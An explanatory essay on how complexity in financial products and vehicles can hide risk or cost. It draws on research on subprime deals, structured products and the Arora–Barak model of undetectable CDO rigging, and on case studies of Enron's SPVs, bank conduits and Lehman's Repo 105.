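The payment rules may explain some of it. While borrowers are paying on time, a deal's rules can release spare cash to the holder of the lowest-ranked claim, usually the issuer. If borrowers later default, that cash is no longer there to protect the AAA investors. Ghent and colleagues cite a press report about Carrington Capital Management, which collected the payments on some securitised loans and also owned the lowest-ranked claim. By changing the terms of overdue loans so that they counted as up to date, it could release millions of dollars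 to itself. The more complicated the payment rules, the harder it is for investors to spot such opportunities in advance.

Most people, including many executives who sold subprime securities, also underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. That shared mistake would hurt investors in both simple and complex deals, so it explains the widespread losses better than it explains why complex deals did worse than simple ones from the same year. It could explain both if complex deals were more sensitive to house prices.

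### When structured products help

Some structured products seem to have benefited their buyers. *Can Financial Innovation Solve Household Reluctance to Take Risk?* (Calvet, Célérier and colleagues, 2017) followed the whole population of Sweden, where 11% of households bought a structured product within five years of their introduction. Many households keep nearly all their savings in cash and miss the higher returns that shares have usually earned. The share of savings in risky assets rose twice as much among households that bought structured products as among those that didn't. Keener investors may have bought more of everything, so the study also compared households according to whether their bank happened to offer the products. The effect remained and was largest for older and less wealthy households.

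Célérier and Vallée, two of the researchers, attribute the contrast with their European results to differences in the products. In Sweden, 98% of the products promised to repay at least their face value, but many buyers paid more than face value, so the protection covered about 94% of the price on average. The Swedish products also had only moderately complex formulas, and wealthier households bought the more complex products.

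Even a protected product could mislead investors. In 2004, Swedbank sold Spax Pension 284d, which promised investors their money back after eight years plus 105% of the rise in a Swedish stock index. It measured the rise by averaging monthly index readings. If the index doubled at a steady pace, the average reading would show a gain of 50%, and the investor would earn 52.5% instead of 105%. Calvet and colleagues conclude that people bought such products either because they particularly disliked losses or because they misjudged the likely returns, and that only the first reason is a clear sign that the products met a need.

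*Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) used the Brazilian securities regulator's records of 43,223 products and found that complex ones returned 3.5% less than simple ones on average. The shortfall was concentrated among people who had never traded shares or derivatives. Those who had traded before did better, although they were less wealthy and less likely to have a degree. This was partly because they bought through independent brokers, who appear to have screened out bad products. The shortfall was also concentrated in products that banks sold directly, especially banks with less capital or more customer complaints.

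Complexity can also move money from one investor to another. In *Asset complexity and the return gap*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the returns of naive and sophisticated investors in China over three years. The gap was roughly ten times as large in a type of complex fund as in simple funds. An earlier draft, *Exploited by Complexity*, describes this as a transfer from poor to rich investors. The sophisticated investors resembled the alert hotel guests, who gain when others overlook a fee.

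### Why a good product might be complex

In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, sellers of good products sometimes complicate them. To see why, suppose a buyer gains 10 from a good product and loses 10 from a bad one, so the buyer accepts if the product is more likely to be good than bad. The buyer starts out 60% confident that the product is good and then examines it.

If the product is simple, the buyer's examination is right 80% of the time. After an unfavourable result, the buyer's confidence that the product is good falls to 27%, and the buyer refuses. The seller of a good product therefore loses the sale 20% of the time through bad luck. If the product is so complex that the examination is right only 55% of the time, the buyer is still 55% confident that the product is good after an unfavourable result, and accepts anyway. Sellers of good and bad products both gain from complexity,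 so the buyer can't use it to tell them apart.

The incentive reverses if the buyer starts out only 40% confident that the product is good. The buyer will then reject a complex product whatever an examination shows, but has a 20% chance of mistakenly accepting a bad product that is simple.

Sellers in the full model also choose how good to make the product, and they earn more from selling a bad one. When buyers want the product more or sellers face less competition, products become more complex and worse. When the seller's interests move closer to the buyer's, products become more complex but better, because buyers have good reason to trust the seller and rely less on their own checks. Competition makes products simpler in this model, but it makes prices more confusing in Carlin's model of complicated prices. Carlin's firms use complexity to discourage buyers from comparing them with rivals,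 while sellers in this model use it to influence what buyers learn about the product being sold.

Asriyan and colleagues suggest that the European trend towards worse and more complex products could reflect growing demand for fairly safe investments and growing trust in financial advisers. But the buyers in their model are rational, and rational buyers wouldn't keep accepting products that are worse on average than the alternative. The model therefore doesn't easily explain the American products, which were expected to do worse than cash, though it may fit Sweden better.

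### Was the confusion intended?

None of these researchers had internal documents in which a bank explained why it had made a formula complicated. Ghent and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of what the underwriters intended. Authorities have fined several banks, including BNP Paribas, UBS and Santander, for misleading investors when selling structured products. Those fines don't show that the banks designed the products to confuse investors, because a bank can misdescribe a simple product too.

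The best evidence of intent is that many products cost more than a simpler alternative and do nothing better. Vokata found this for thousands of products by comparing them with listed options. The issuers also tended to choose volatile shares, which support a high headline rate but make heavy losses more likely. Brokers earned more commission on these products than on the better alternatives. An issuer who wanted to serve the customer would have little reason to design the product this way.

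The comparable evidence for mortgage securities is weaker. Dividing a deal into more pieces can give different investors what they want. *Deal complexity, loan performance, and the pricing of commercial mortgage backed securities* (Furfine, 2011) describes a case from that year in which banks split one $583.5 million security into three because investors wanted loans of different lengths. Ghent and colleagues tested whether subprime issuers had tailored loan groups to different investors in the same way. They found that groups within a deal were more alike than groups in different deals, so tailoring can't explain most of the division, though it may have had some other benefit.

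Valkanov and Ghent (2014) wrote in an early version of their paper that issuers used complexity "as a sales device", but in the published abstract they say only that the results are consistent with complexity obscuring quality.

A 2013 disclosure rule provides another test. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, began requiring issuers to publish their own estimate of what each structured product was worth. If issuers had depended on complexity to hide their fees, the rule should have forced fees down, but Vokata found no significant fall linked to it. Fees did decline between 2010 and 2015, but they were still high enough at the end to make expected returns negative. Buyers may have overlooked the estimate or cared more about the headline rate. Either way, issuers could charge high fees without hiding them completely.

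*Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, the final version of Célérier and Vallée's European study (2017), calls complexity a "by-product" of attracting investors who want high returns. To advertise 8% when safe investments pay 3%, a bank has to make the product's other terms worse for investors, and each condition it adds makes the formula longer. On this view, the bank's aim is to offer a high headline rate, and investors' confusion is a side effect.

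Banks may still have kept the complexity on purpose, because more complex products had larger hidden markups but not higher disclosed fees. There is therefore strong evidence that banks designed many products to sell for more than they were worth, and it is reasonable to suspect that they valued investors' confusion. The evidence doesn't prove that any particular formula was meant to confuse.

### Were regulators misled?

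Regulators knew that households struggled with these products. Benson's *Assessing good value* quotes Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) as saying that most consumers would probably have difficulty calculating a structured product's fair value. Norway banned sales to ordinary investors in 2008. In 2010, France limited formulas to three features if the investor's capital was at risk. By Célérier and Vallée's count, Fixeo would just have met that limit. The FSA later set out what it expected of firms developing such products, so that it could step in before customers lost money.

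European law was slower to cover these products. From 2007, EU rules required sellers to check whether a complex product was suitable or appropriate for the customer. Most retail structured products escaped the checks because they were legally set up as ordinary investment funds, which the rules classed as "non-complex" whatever formula they used. They were therefore exempt even if regulators understood the formula. The same rules required sellers to disclose their fees. Célérier and Vallée suggest this may have encouraged banks to move their charges into the formula, but they couldn't measure the effect because the rules took effect at the same time as the financial crisis.

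Rating agencies, which investors relied on to judge the risk of mortgage securities, seem to have understood them less well. In their 2014 version, Valkanov and Ghent reported that the agencies were more lenient with complex deals. In the 2016 draft, Ghent and colleagues found no sign that the agencies realised these deals were riskier. Neither result shows what government regulators believed, but regulators lacked basic information. Until May 2011, nobody had to report trades in these securities to any central body, and for most of the period the prospectus supplements did not name the firm behind the deal.

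With enough information, an overseer can value a retail structured product even if a household can't. Vokata wrote software that translated the descriptions of more than 28,000 products into formulas and then priced them. The results almost perfectly matched later market prices where these existed. Much of the work goes into building the software, so checking one more product takes little extra work. CDOs made from mortgage securities are harder to value this way. Ghent and colleagues left them out of their study partly because the payment records and prospectuses were so difficult to obtain.

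## Can a seller build a product that no one can check?

Vokata's software could price thousands of structured products because each had a formula that a computer could evaluate quickly. Some calculations are too long for any computer, and a seller might exploit that. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) model a bank that publishes the full contents of everything it sells but keeps secret which loans are bad. They argue that the bank can rig its products in a way that no buyer or regulator could detect in a realistic amount of time. The argument depends on an unproven mathematical conjecture.

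### Multiplying and factoring

Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 with pen and paper. It takes much longer to start from the answer, 39,888,977, and work out which two numbers produced it. The gap widens rapidly as the numbers grow. Computer scientists believe that no ordinary computer could factor a well-chosen 1,000-digit number in any plausible time, although a person can easily create one by multiplying two 500-digit numbers.

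A seller could base a contract on a number whose factors only the seller knows. Arora and colleagues imagine one that pays only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the factors. The seller can estimate what the contract is worth, but even Goldman Sachs could not work it out. Nobody would buy such a strange contract, so the researchers looked for a similar puzzle inside ordinary-looking CDOs.

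### Rigging a thousand pools

Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with an independent 50% chance of default. (Real loans are much safer, but this keeps the arithmetic simple.) A product based on the pool, which Arora and colleagues call a binary CDO, pays a fixed sum if no more than 65 loans default, and nothing otherwise. On average 50 loans default, with a standard deviation of 5, so the product has only a 0.09% chance of paying nothing.

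If 30 of the loans are certain to default, the product fails whenever more than 35 of the other 70 do, which has a 45% chance of happening. Five such loans would raise the chance of failure to only 0.37%. Because six times as many bad loans add more than 160 times as much risk, a bank that wants its products to fail should concentrate the bad loans in a few pools.

Now suppose the bank sells 1,000 of these products. It fills them with loans from 1,000 classes, each made up of 100 similar loans. One class might be New Jersey mortgages to borrowers with similar credit scores. Every loan in 50 of the classes will default, so 5% of all the loans are bad, and only the bank knows which classes these are.

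| Where the bank puts the bad loans | Expected failures among 1,000 products |
|---|---|
| There are no bad loans | 0.9 |
| Five in every pool | 3.7 |
| 30 in each of 60 pools, and the rest spread evenly | 29.4 |

The bank gains from the extra failures because it keeps whatever the loans pay beyond what it owes on the products. If 66 loans in a pool default, the buyer gets nothing and the bank keeps the payments on the other 34.

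Economists had argued that CDOs protect buyers from this kind of hidden knowledge. In a 2005 model by Peter DeMarzo, a bank puts all its loans into one CDO, sells the safest claim and keeps the riskiest. The value of the safest claim barely depends on how many loans are bad, and the bank shows its confidence in the loans by keeping the rest. Arora and colleagues change one assumption. Their bank has too many loans for a single CDO, so it sells many CDOs and decides which loans go into each.

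### Looking for the rigged pools

A buyer can look for rigging without knowing which loans are bad. The buyer can draw one row of dots for the loan classes and another for the products, and join each product to every class it contains. If the bank assigned loans at random, the lines will be spread fairly evenly. If it rigged some products, a group of products will have unusually many lines to a particular group of classes. Computer scientists call a network of dots and lines a graph, and this pattern a planted dense subgraph. Arora and colleagues call it a booby trap.

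With unlimited time, the buyer could check every set of 50 classes to see whether any group of products contains too many of them, but there are about 10<sup>85</sup> such sets.

There are quicker tests, and one would catch the bank in this example. It counts the classes that each pair of pools shares, which a computer could do in moments. Two ordinary pools share about 10 classes, while two rigged ones share about 23. In an honest portfolio, only about 20 of the 500,000 pairs would share 23 or more. The rigged portfolio would have roughly 1,000 more such pairs, all among the same 60 pools.

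The claim that rigging is undetectable concerns much larger pools. As a pool grows, the number of bad loans needed to sink it grows only with the square root of the pool's size. A pool of 100 loans takes 30 bad ones (30%) to sink, but a pool of 10,000 takes only 300 (3%), which leave a much fainter pattern. The conjecture is that if the pattern is faint enough, no efficient algorithm can tell a rigged portfolio from a random one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning no faster growth in running time than a fixed power of the portfolio's size.

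It isn't clear how large a portfolio would have to be before no one could check it. In one part of their paper, Arora and colleagues choose proportions that would imply about 4.6 million loan classes and 215,000 products if each pool held 100 loans. They say most of their effects are already significant with numbers in the thousands, but they don't measure how long a real portfolio would take to check. A reader raised this objection in the comments on Princeton CITP's blog post about the paper, *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*.

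### Lemon cost and the cost of complexity

The term "lemon cost" comes from an example about used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 to a buyer, but 20% of cars are worthless "lemons" that look fine. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. The owner of a working car will accept this only if they value the car at least $200 less than the buyer does, and this minimum gap of $200 is the lemon cost.

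Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost of a portfolio of products as

Δ(F) = E[F | no bad classes] − min E[F | bad classes],

where F is the portfolio's total payoff, E is the expected value, and the minimum means that the bank puts the bad classes where they do the most harm. The cost of complexity is the extra lemon cost that the bank can impose without buyers noticing:

cost of complexity = max E<sub>P</sub>[Δ(F)] − E<sub>R</sub>[Δ(F)].

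Here R is a random way of filling the pools, and the maximum is taken over every method P that buyers with realistic computing power can't distinguish from R. If each of the 1,000 products in the example pays $1 million, the lemon cost is about $2.8 million when the bank spreads the bad loans evenly and $28.5 million when it rigs 60 pools. Rigging that buyers couldn't detect would therefore cost them an extra $25.7 million.

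The paper's main results compare lemon costs for several products. The table below gives the formulas for N loan classes, n of them bad, and M products with D loans each. The numbers in brackets are for 4,000 classes, 200 of them bad, and 1,000 products with 100 loans each. One unit is what a class would pay if none of its loans defaulted. The formulas omit constant factors, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

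| Product | Random pools | Undetectably rigged pools |
|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | n (200) | n (200) |
| Binary CDO | nN/(M√D) (80) | n√(N/M) (400) |
| Ordinary CDO | nN/(MD) (8) | n√(N/(MD)) (40) |
| Binary CDO-squared | close to 0 | N/4 (1,000) |

Each binary CDO is worth roughly N/M, or 4 units. Even random pools contain some accidental clusters, which the bank could use to make about n/√D products fail. That is 20 products, for a loss of 80 units. A planted trap can cover about n√(M/N) products, or 100, before known tests would detect it. The loss is then 400 units, twice what the bad loans would have cost people who bought the loans directly.

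Rigging an ordinary CDO does less damage because the CDO passes on whatever the surviving loans pay. The lemon cost rises from 8 to 40, still well below 200. The claim that CDOs can make the lemon problem worse than selling loans directly therefore depends on products that pay all or nothing. Arora and colleagues reply that losses on ordinary CDOs can also be abrupt in practice, because even a small loss may lead to a rating downgrade or a lawsuit.

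A CDO-squared is a CDO made from other CDOs, and it magnifies the difference between honest and rigged pools. Suppose one fails if more than 16 of the 1,000 products in the earlier example fail. If the bank spreads the bad loans evenly, the CDO-squared fails less than one time in a million. If the bank rigs 60 pools, it fails more than 99% of the time.

Honest banks suffer too, because they can't easily prove that they haven't rigged their products. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that has an average number of bad loans and values a future payment at 90% of the same amount in cash. If the bank sells its loans directly, buyers' suspicion costs it about 6.2% of what the portfolio would be worth without bad loans. Selling a single well-designed CDO reduces the cost to 1%. Selling many CDOs costs 2.3% if buyers have unlimited computing power but 8.5% if they don't, almost as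 much as selling nothing (9%).

### Is the puzzle really hard?

The assumption that planted dense subgraphs are hard to find is stronger than P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in computer science. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. It concerns the hardest cases of each problem, whereas the bank needs typical cases to be hard. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary on the paper, calls the assumption plausible but less standard, and possibly false. Barak and two other computer scientists had proposed a similar assumption as a basis for encryption, though with smaller hidden groups. A moderately better search algorithm would reduce how much a bank could gain but might not end the problem.

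Researchers in 2026 still only conjecture that such problems are hard. Some of the support comes from the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of dots in a network that are all joined to each other. *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (2026) lists work showing that, in certain ranges, planted dense subgraphs are at least as hard to find as planted cliques. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) offers better ways to find cliques whose size is about the square root of the number of dots in the network, but it assumes that no efficient method can find substantially smaller ones.

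Another kind of evidence has become weaker. Researchers often show that tests based on counting small patterns fail, and infer that every efficient algorithm will fail too. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) does this for dense subgraphs. But *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites *The polynomial-time low-degree conjecture is false* (2026), which rejects a general version of the inference. The inference could still be right about dense subgraphs.

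AI is also changing the mathematics quickly. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on November 23, 2026. P ≠ NP was still a conjecture. Five days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported rumours of unpublished results in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, but rumours are weak evidence. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that the bank's puzzle is hard, because typical cases might still be easy. A fast general method for solving NP problems would let an overseer find the bank's trap, because a dense group is easy to verify once found. If the puzzle is as hard as assumed, however, even an overseer with far better AI couldn't find the trap in a large enough portfolio.

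A large quantum computer could factor big numbers quickly, but Arora and colleagues see no sign that it would help find dense subgraphs.

### Did banks do this?

The paper shows that undetectable rigging is possible under its assumptions, not that any bank did it. In the comments on Princeton CITP's post, Barak agreed that the researchers had not thoroughly studied actual derivatives. He argued that real products should be harder to check than those in a simple model. His argument is reasonable for a buyer who wants an exact price, but real portfolios may be smaller, or have regularities that make rigging easier to spot.

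The model also needs each class of loans to appear in many products. Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, notes that a single mortgage typically doesn't. Such overlap is more common in CDOs based on credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, because many swaps can refer to the same borrower. Similar mortgages from one market can also serve as a class.

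The nearest real case is Abacus, a CDO that Goldman Sachs sold before the financial crisis. The SEC alleged in 2010 that Goldman had worked with Paulson, an investor betting against the mortgages, to select particularly bad ones. The two banks that bought it lost almost $1 billion within months, according to a simplified version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that Arora and colleagues published in 2011. The buyers didn't know how Goldman had chosen the mortgages. If the allegation was right, Goldman relied on that ignorance and didn't need a product that was mathematically hard to check.

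Other banks wouldn't have needed an uncheckable product either. Rating agencies assessed CDOs with simple simulations, which can miss a planted group even when better algorithms would find it. A bank could have rigged its pools crudely and expected nobody to run the right test. The high default rates that Ghent and colleagues measured in complex mortgage deals therefore can't show whether anyone built an uncheckable product.

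A bank that rigged its products might also lose its reputation. In their slides *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, Arora and colleagues accept that reputation can solve any lemon problem, but they quote Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, admitting in 2008 that he had been wrong to trust banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders. Reputation also works poorly if customers can't tell rigging from bad luck.

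Some products may be too hard to price even when nobody cheats. Zuckerman cites *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, in which Braverman and Pasricha prove that options on other options can be computationally intractable to price. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so traders may still be able to price the ones they normally buy.

### Can buyers prove it afterwards?

Once loans start to default, the buyer has much more information. In the example of 1,000 products, about 27 of the 29 failures come from the 60 rigged pools. An investigator could compare the failed products and see that they shared many loan classes. Every loan in those classes would also have defaulted, which would almost never happen in a good class.

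The bank can avoid this by choosing less obvious lemons. Suppose each good class has a default rate between 20% and 80%, and each bad class between 50% and 80%. The averages, 50% and 65%, differ enough for rigging to work, but half of the good classes look just like bad ones. If many honest products also fail, no one can tell from the list of failures which pools the bank rigged.

Arora and colleagues prove that the trap can stay hidden in this situation, but only by using a somewhat different model and a separate assumption about hardness. In that model, buyers may be able to tell that the portfolio contains a trap, but they can't find it, which makes it difficult to prove in court that the bank cheated.

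This also makes the theory hard to test. If rigging leaves no recognisable trace, the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it never happened, and no evidence that it did. Memos and emails, which reveal intent in other cases, would be more useful here than any analysis of the products.

### Products that resist rigging

One remedy is to change the formula that decides whether a product pays. Ordinary CDOs are vulnerable because they depend on the total number of defaults, which a fairly small group of bad loans can shift. A 2009 draft of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues) proposes two alternative formulas.

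The first product pays if an odd number of its loans pay. As long as one loan is a fair coin toss, the product's chance of paying is exactly 50%, however many of the others are bad. To change the odds, the bank would have to fill nearly the whole pool with bad loans, which would be easier to detect. But few investors would want a product that can start paying because one more borrower defaults. Anyone who could influence the last loan would also control the outcome.

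The second design is a tree of majorities. For example, the bank divides nine loans into three groups of three. A group counts as paying if at least two of its loans pay, and the product pays if at least two groups do. Larger trees repeat the process. In a tree of 59,049 loans, 243 bad ones raise the chance of failure from 50% to at most 62%. The same 243 would raise it to 84% if the product depended on a simple majority of all the loans. Rigging the tree would therefore take so many bad loans that an investigator could identify the rigged products after the defaults, and the contract could impose a large fine.

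An honest tree fails half the time in this model, so it can't replace the safe claims that make CDOs attractive. An honest bank could also be fined if a buyer found a cluster that arose by accident. In their slides, Arora and colleagues describe the design as a very preliminary proof of concept.

Zuckerman keeps the ordinary CDO but restricts how the bank fills the pools. The bank must follow a published diagram of which positions go into which products, though it still decides which loan goes in which position. The diagram is an expander graph, in which any small group of positions connects to almost as many different products as possible, so wherever the bank puts its bad loans, few products can contain more than one. Checking an arbitrary diagram for dense groups may be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct a diagram that provably has none. A buyer then only has to check that the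 bank followed it.

Requiring the bank to fill the pools at random would be simpler but less secure. If the bank generated the random numbers from a clock time, for example, it could keep trying new times until it found an arrangement it liked. Arora and colleagues suggest using random numbers from a trusted public authority, but banks often have other constraints on which loans they can combine.

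A regulator could require the diagram, or honest banks could adopt it to attract buyers. Zuckerman's proof also allows for loans that tend to default together when the economy weakens, which makes it more realistic than the tree. However, the proof requires an average of fewer than one bad loan per product. The example of 1,000 products averages five per product, so the guarantee would not apply.

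## How do off-balance-sheet vehicles keep debt out of view?

A company can keep debt off its balance sheet by borrowing through a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) set up so that accountants treat it as somebody else's. Suppose a company with equity of 100 and debts of 300 borrows another 100 through an SPV and promises to repay the SPV's lenders. Its balance sheet will show debts of three times its equity, although it owes four times. Companies usually disclose such promises in the notes to the accounts, if they disclose them at all.

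### Enron's SPVs

In the 1990s, US accounting rules let a company leave a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the SPV and kept equity worth at least 3% of its assets at risk. An SPV with $100 million of assets therefore needed only $3 million from an outsider and could borrow the other $97 million. Enron used this rule repeatedly. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), delivered to Enron's board two months after the company went bankrupt, examined the results.

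Enron ran an investment partnership called JEDI jointly with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Because the two shared control, Enron could leave JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. When Enron wanted to buy CalPERS out in 1997, it needed a new partner to avoid consolidating JEDI, which would have meant including JEDI's assets and debts in its own accounts. It helped one of its employees, Michael Kopper, set up a special-purpose vehicle called Chewco as the new partner. They couldn't find an outsider to put up the 3% equity required to keep Chewco off Enron's balance sheet, so they financed it almost entirely with debt, and Enron left both Chewco and JEDI out of its accounts anyway.

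Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not look closely at Chewco until 2001, when they concluded that it had failed the test from the start. Correcting the accounts for Chewco and another partnership added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000, and removed more than a quarter of the profits it had reported for 1997 and 1999.

Chewco is good evidence that Enron wanted the debt off its balance sheet, but poor evidence that it meant to break the rule. As Powers and colleagues point out, Enron had every reason to make sure that Chewco complied. They could not tell whether someone had been careless or whether Kopper had put his own interests first. (Kopper had invested $125,000, and he and a friend received more than $10 million when Enron bought Chewco out.)

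In 1999 Enron began dealing with two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, which its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed and partly owned. Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of that year, Enron sold them stakes in seven assets. This took the assets off its balance sheet and in some cases gave it a profit. Enron then bought back five of the seven after the reporting period closed, sometimes within months. The partnerships made money every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

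There is some evidence that in three of these deals Enron had agreed beforehand to protect the partnerships from losses. If so, the partnerships had in effect lent Enron money against the assets, and Enron probably should not have recorded the deals as sales. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that some of the repurchases may have had innocent explanations.

### A hedge made of Enron's own shares

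The worst damage came from SPVs called the Raptors, which supposedly insured Enron against losses on its investments. Suppose Enron owned shares in a start-up worth 100, and an SPV promised to cover any fall in their value. The SPV's main asset was Enron stock worth 100, which Enron had supplied. If the start-up's shares fell to 60, Enron would record a loss of 40 on the shares and a gain of 40 on the SPV's promise, so its reported profit would not change. But the SPV could pay only out of what Enron had given it, so Enron had still lost the 40.

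The arrangement could also fail if Enron's shares fell along with the start-up's. If the start-up's shares fell to 30 while Enron's share price halved, the SPV would owe 70 and have only 50 to pay with. Something like this happened to two of the Raptors in late 2000 and early 2001. Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by transferring contracts for more than $800 million of its own stock to the Raptors just before the quarter ended. The board apparently neither knew about the transfer nor authorised it.

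The Raptors accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Powers and colleagues believe these hedging deals inflated earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

Enron's published accounts mentioned its dealings with the partnerships, but Powers and colleagues found the wording obtuse. The notes to the accounts listed the shares, options and promissory notes that had changed hands and disclosed that a senior officer ran the partnerships, but never clearly explained what the deals were for or how they affected Enron's profits. They also left out how much Fastow stood to gain, and implied without adequate support that the terms were as fair as those an outsider would have offered.

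Unlike investors, Andersen had helped design the structures. It charged $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals alone, on top of its audit fees. Its failure to object is easier to explain by a conflict of interest than by the complexity of the structures. Enron's directors also knew about Fastow's conflict of interest and had approved it subject to controls, but their annual reviews consisted of brief presentations by management.

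The Raptors fit the test of a costly structure with no other benefit, since they were extraordinarily complicated and moved no real risk away from Enron. Fastow later pleaded guilty to fraud. It is still unclear whom the complexity was supposed to mislead. Fastow made at least $30 million from the partnerships, and he may have wanted to hide this from Enron as much as he wanted to hide Enron's losses from the market. Powers and colleagues could not ask him because he declined to be interviewed on most matters and they could not compel anyone outside the company to testify.

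### Bank conduits before 2008

Enron broke the accounting rules, but banks in the same period found a way to keep risks outside their capital requirements while largely complying with the rules. A bank would set up an SPV called a conduit, which bought long-term assets such as mortgage securities and paid for them by selling commercial paper, debt that typically falls due within weeks. The conduit had to sell new paper constantly to repay the old. Investors bought the paper because the bank promised to cover any cash shortfall at the conduit. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that banks had moved $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits.

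How much capital a bank needed depended on the wording of its promise. If it gave a credit guarantee, which covered losses on the conduit's assets, regulators treated the assets as if the bank still owned them. If it gave a liquidity guarantee, it promised only to buy paper that the conduit couldn't renew, and only while the conduit's assets were not in default. Regulators considered this much safer and required a tenth as much capital at most. For assets of 1,000 and a standard requirement of 8%, the difference was as follows:

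| How the bank holds or supports the assets | Capital required |
|---|---|
| On its own balance sheet | 80 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | 80 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee | 8 or less |

In practice the two promises protected investors almost equally well. Bad assets usually take months to default officially, but the paper fell due within weeks, so investors could get their money back from the bank before the exception applied. The bank would then be left with the assets.

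Investors began to refuse new commercial paper from conduits in August 2007, after the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that it could no longer value. The banks had to support their conduits and took the losses. Acharya and colleagues calculate that only about 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks most exposed to conduits had the worst stock returns during the run.

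The conduits mainly distorted the capital ratio, on which depositors, shareholders and supervisors all relied. Supervisors could have asked to see the guarantees, and they had written the rule that treated these guarantees leniently. In that sense the conduits were creative compliance and hardly needed to be secret. But because the rule was lenient, supervisors also had little reason to add up the guarantees.

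Banks' use of conduits shows that they wanted to save capital. Acharya and colleagues found that banks with less capital made more use of conduits, and that most conduits had the type of guarantee that qualified for a lower capital requirement. Regulators in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in conduits as for assets on the balance sheet, and banks there did not sponsor such conduits. This is close to testing how firms respond to a rule change, although it compares countries instead of dates. The evidence doesn't show that banks wanted to confuse anyone, and a bank that openly told its supervisor about the guarantee would have saved just as much capital.

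### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, the New York investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, hid debt without leaving any assets in an SPV. It used repos, which are among the most common ways for a bank to borrow. In a repo, the bank hands over bonds for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. This is treated as a loan secured by the bonds, so the bonds stay on the bank's balance sheet and the duty to repay appears among its debts.

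A bank normally hands over bonds worth slightly more than the cash it borrows, perhaps 102 for every 100. Lehman handed over at least 105 in what it called a Repo 105. According to the official report on the collapse, quoted by Institutional Investor, accounting rules allowed Lehman to treat the loan as a sale because of the extra collateral. Under this reasoning, a bank still controls its bonds if it holds enough cash to replace them. Lehman argued that it had given up control because 100 in cash was not enough to replace bonds worth 105, even though it had agreed to take the bonds back within days.

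Here is what the difference does to a bank with assets of 1,000 and equity of 40. In both cases the bank raises 100 in cash and uses it to pay off other debts:

| | Before | After an ordinary repo | After a Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 300 | 300 | 195 |
| Other assets | 700 | 700 | 705 |
| Total assets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Debts | 960 | 960 | 860 |
| Equity | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Assets ÷ equity | 25 | 25 | 22.5 |

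The extra 5 in other assets is the bank's claim to the surplus collateral. After the ordinary repo, the bank has replaced 100 of old debt with 100 of new debt. After the Repo 105, it owes just as much, but the new debt doesn't appear on its balance sheet. A few days into the next quarter, the bank borrows 100 and buys back the bonds, and its balance sheet again matches the first column.

Lehman did this on a large scale in its last year. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, told a Senate subcommittee that the amounts were $38.6 billion at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion at the end of the first quarter of 2008 and $50.38 billion at the end of the second (Valukas, 2011, *The Role of the Accounting Profession in Preventing Another Financial Crisis*). Rating agencies were watching Lehman's net leverage, a version of the ratio in the last row of the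 table that leaves out certain low-risk assets. Lehman reported net leverage of 12.1 for the second quarter of 2008, when it would have been 13.9 without Repo 105.

Lehman's executives wanted to cut leverage by selling property and loans, but many of these assets would have fetched far less than their value in Lehman's books. A sale at a low price would have suggested that the rest were overvalued too. Repo 105 avoided this problem because it used bonds that were easy to sell and left the troubled assets on Lehman's balance sheet.

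### What it cost and who knew

The evidence of intent is stronger for Lehman's device than for any of the other vehicles. Valukas quotes executives who called it a "gimmick" and "window dressing", and one who described it as a "drug we r on". Martin Kelly, Lehman's former global financial controller, said the transactions had no substance. In February 2008 the head of one trading group told a colleague that he needed another $2 billion off the balance sheet, and that cost was irrelevant.

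Repo 105 cost Lehman more than an ordinary repo, which it could have done with the same bonds and much the same counterparties. A need for short-term money, the purpose some witnesses gave, therefore can't explain why Lehman chose the more expensive method. No US law firm would confirm that the transactions were true sales, so Lehman obtained an opinion under English law from the London firm Linklaters, and its American businesses sent their bonds to a London subsidiary to take part.

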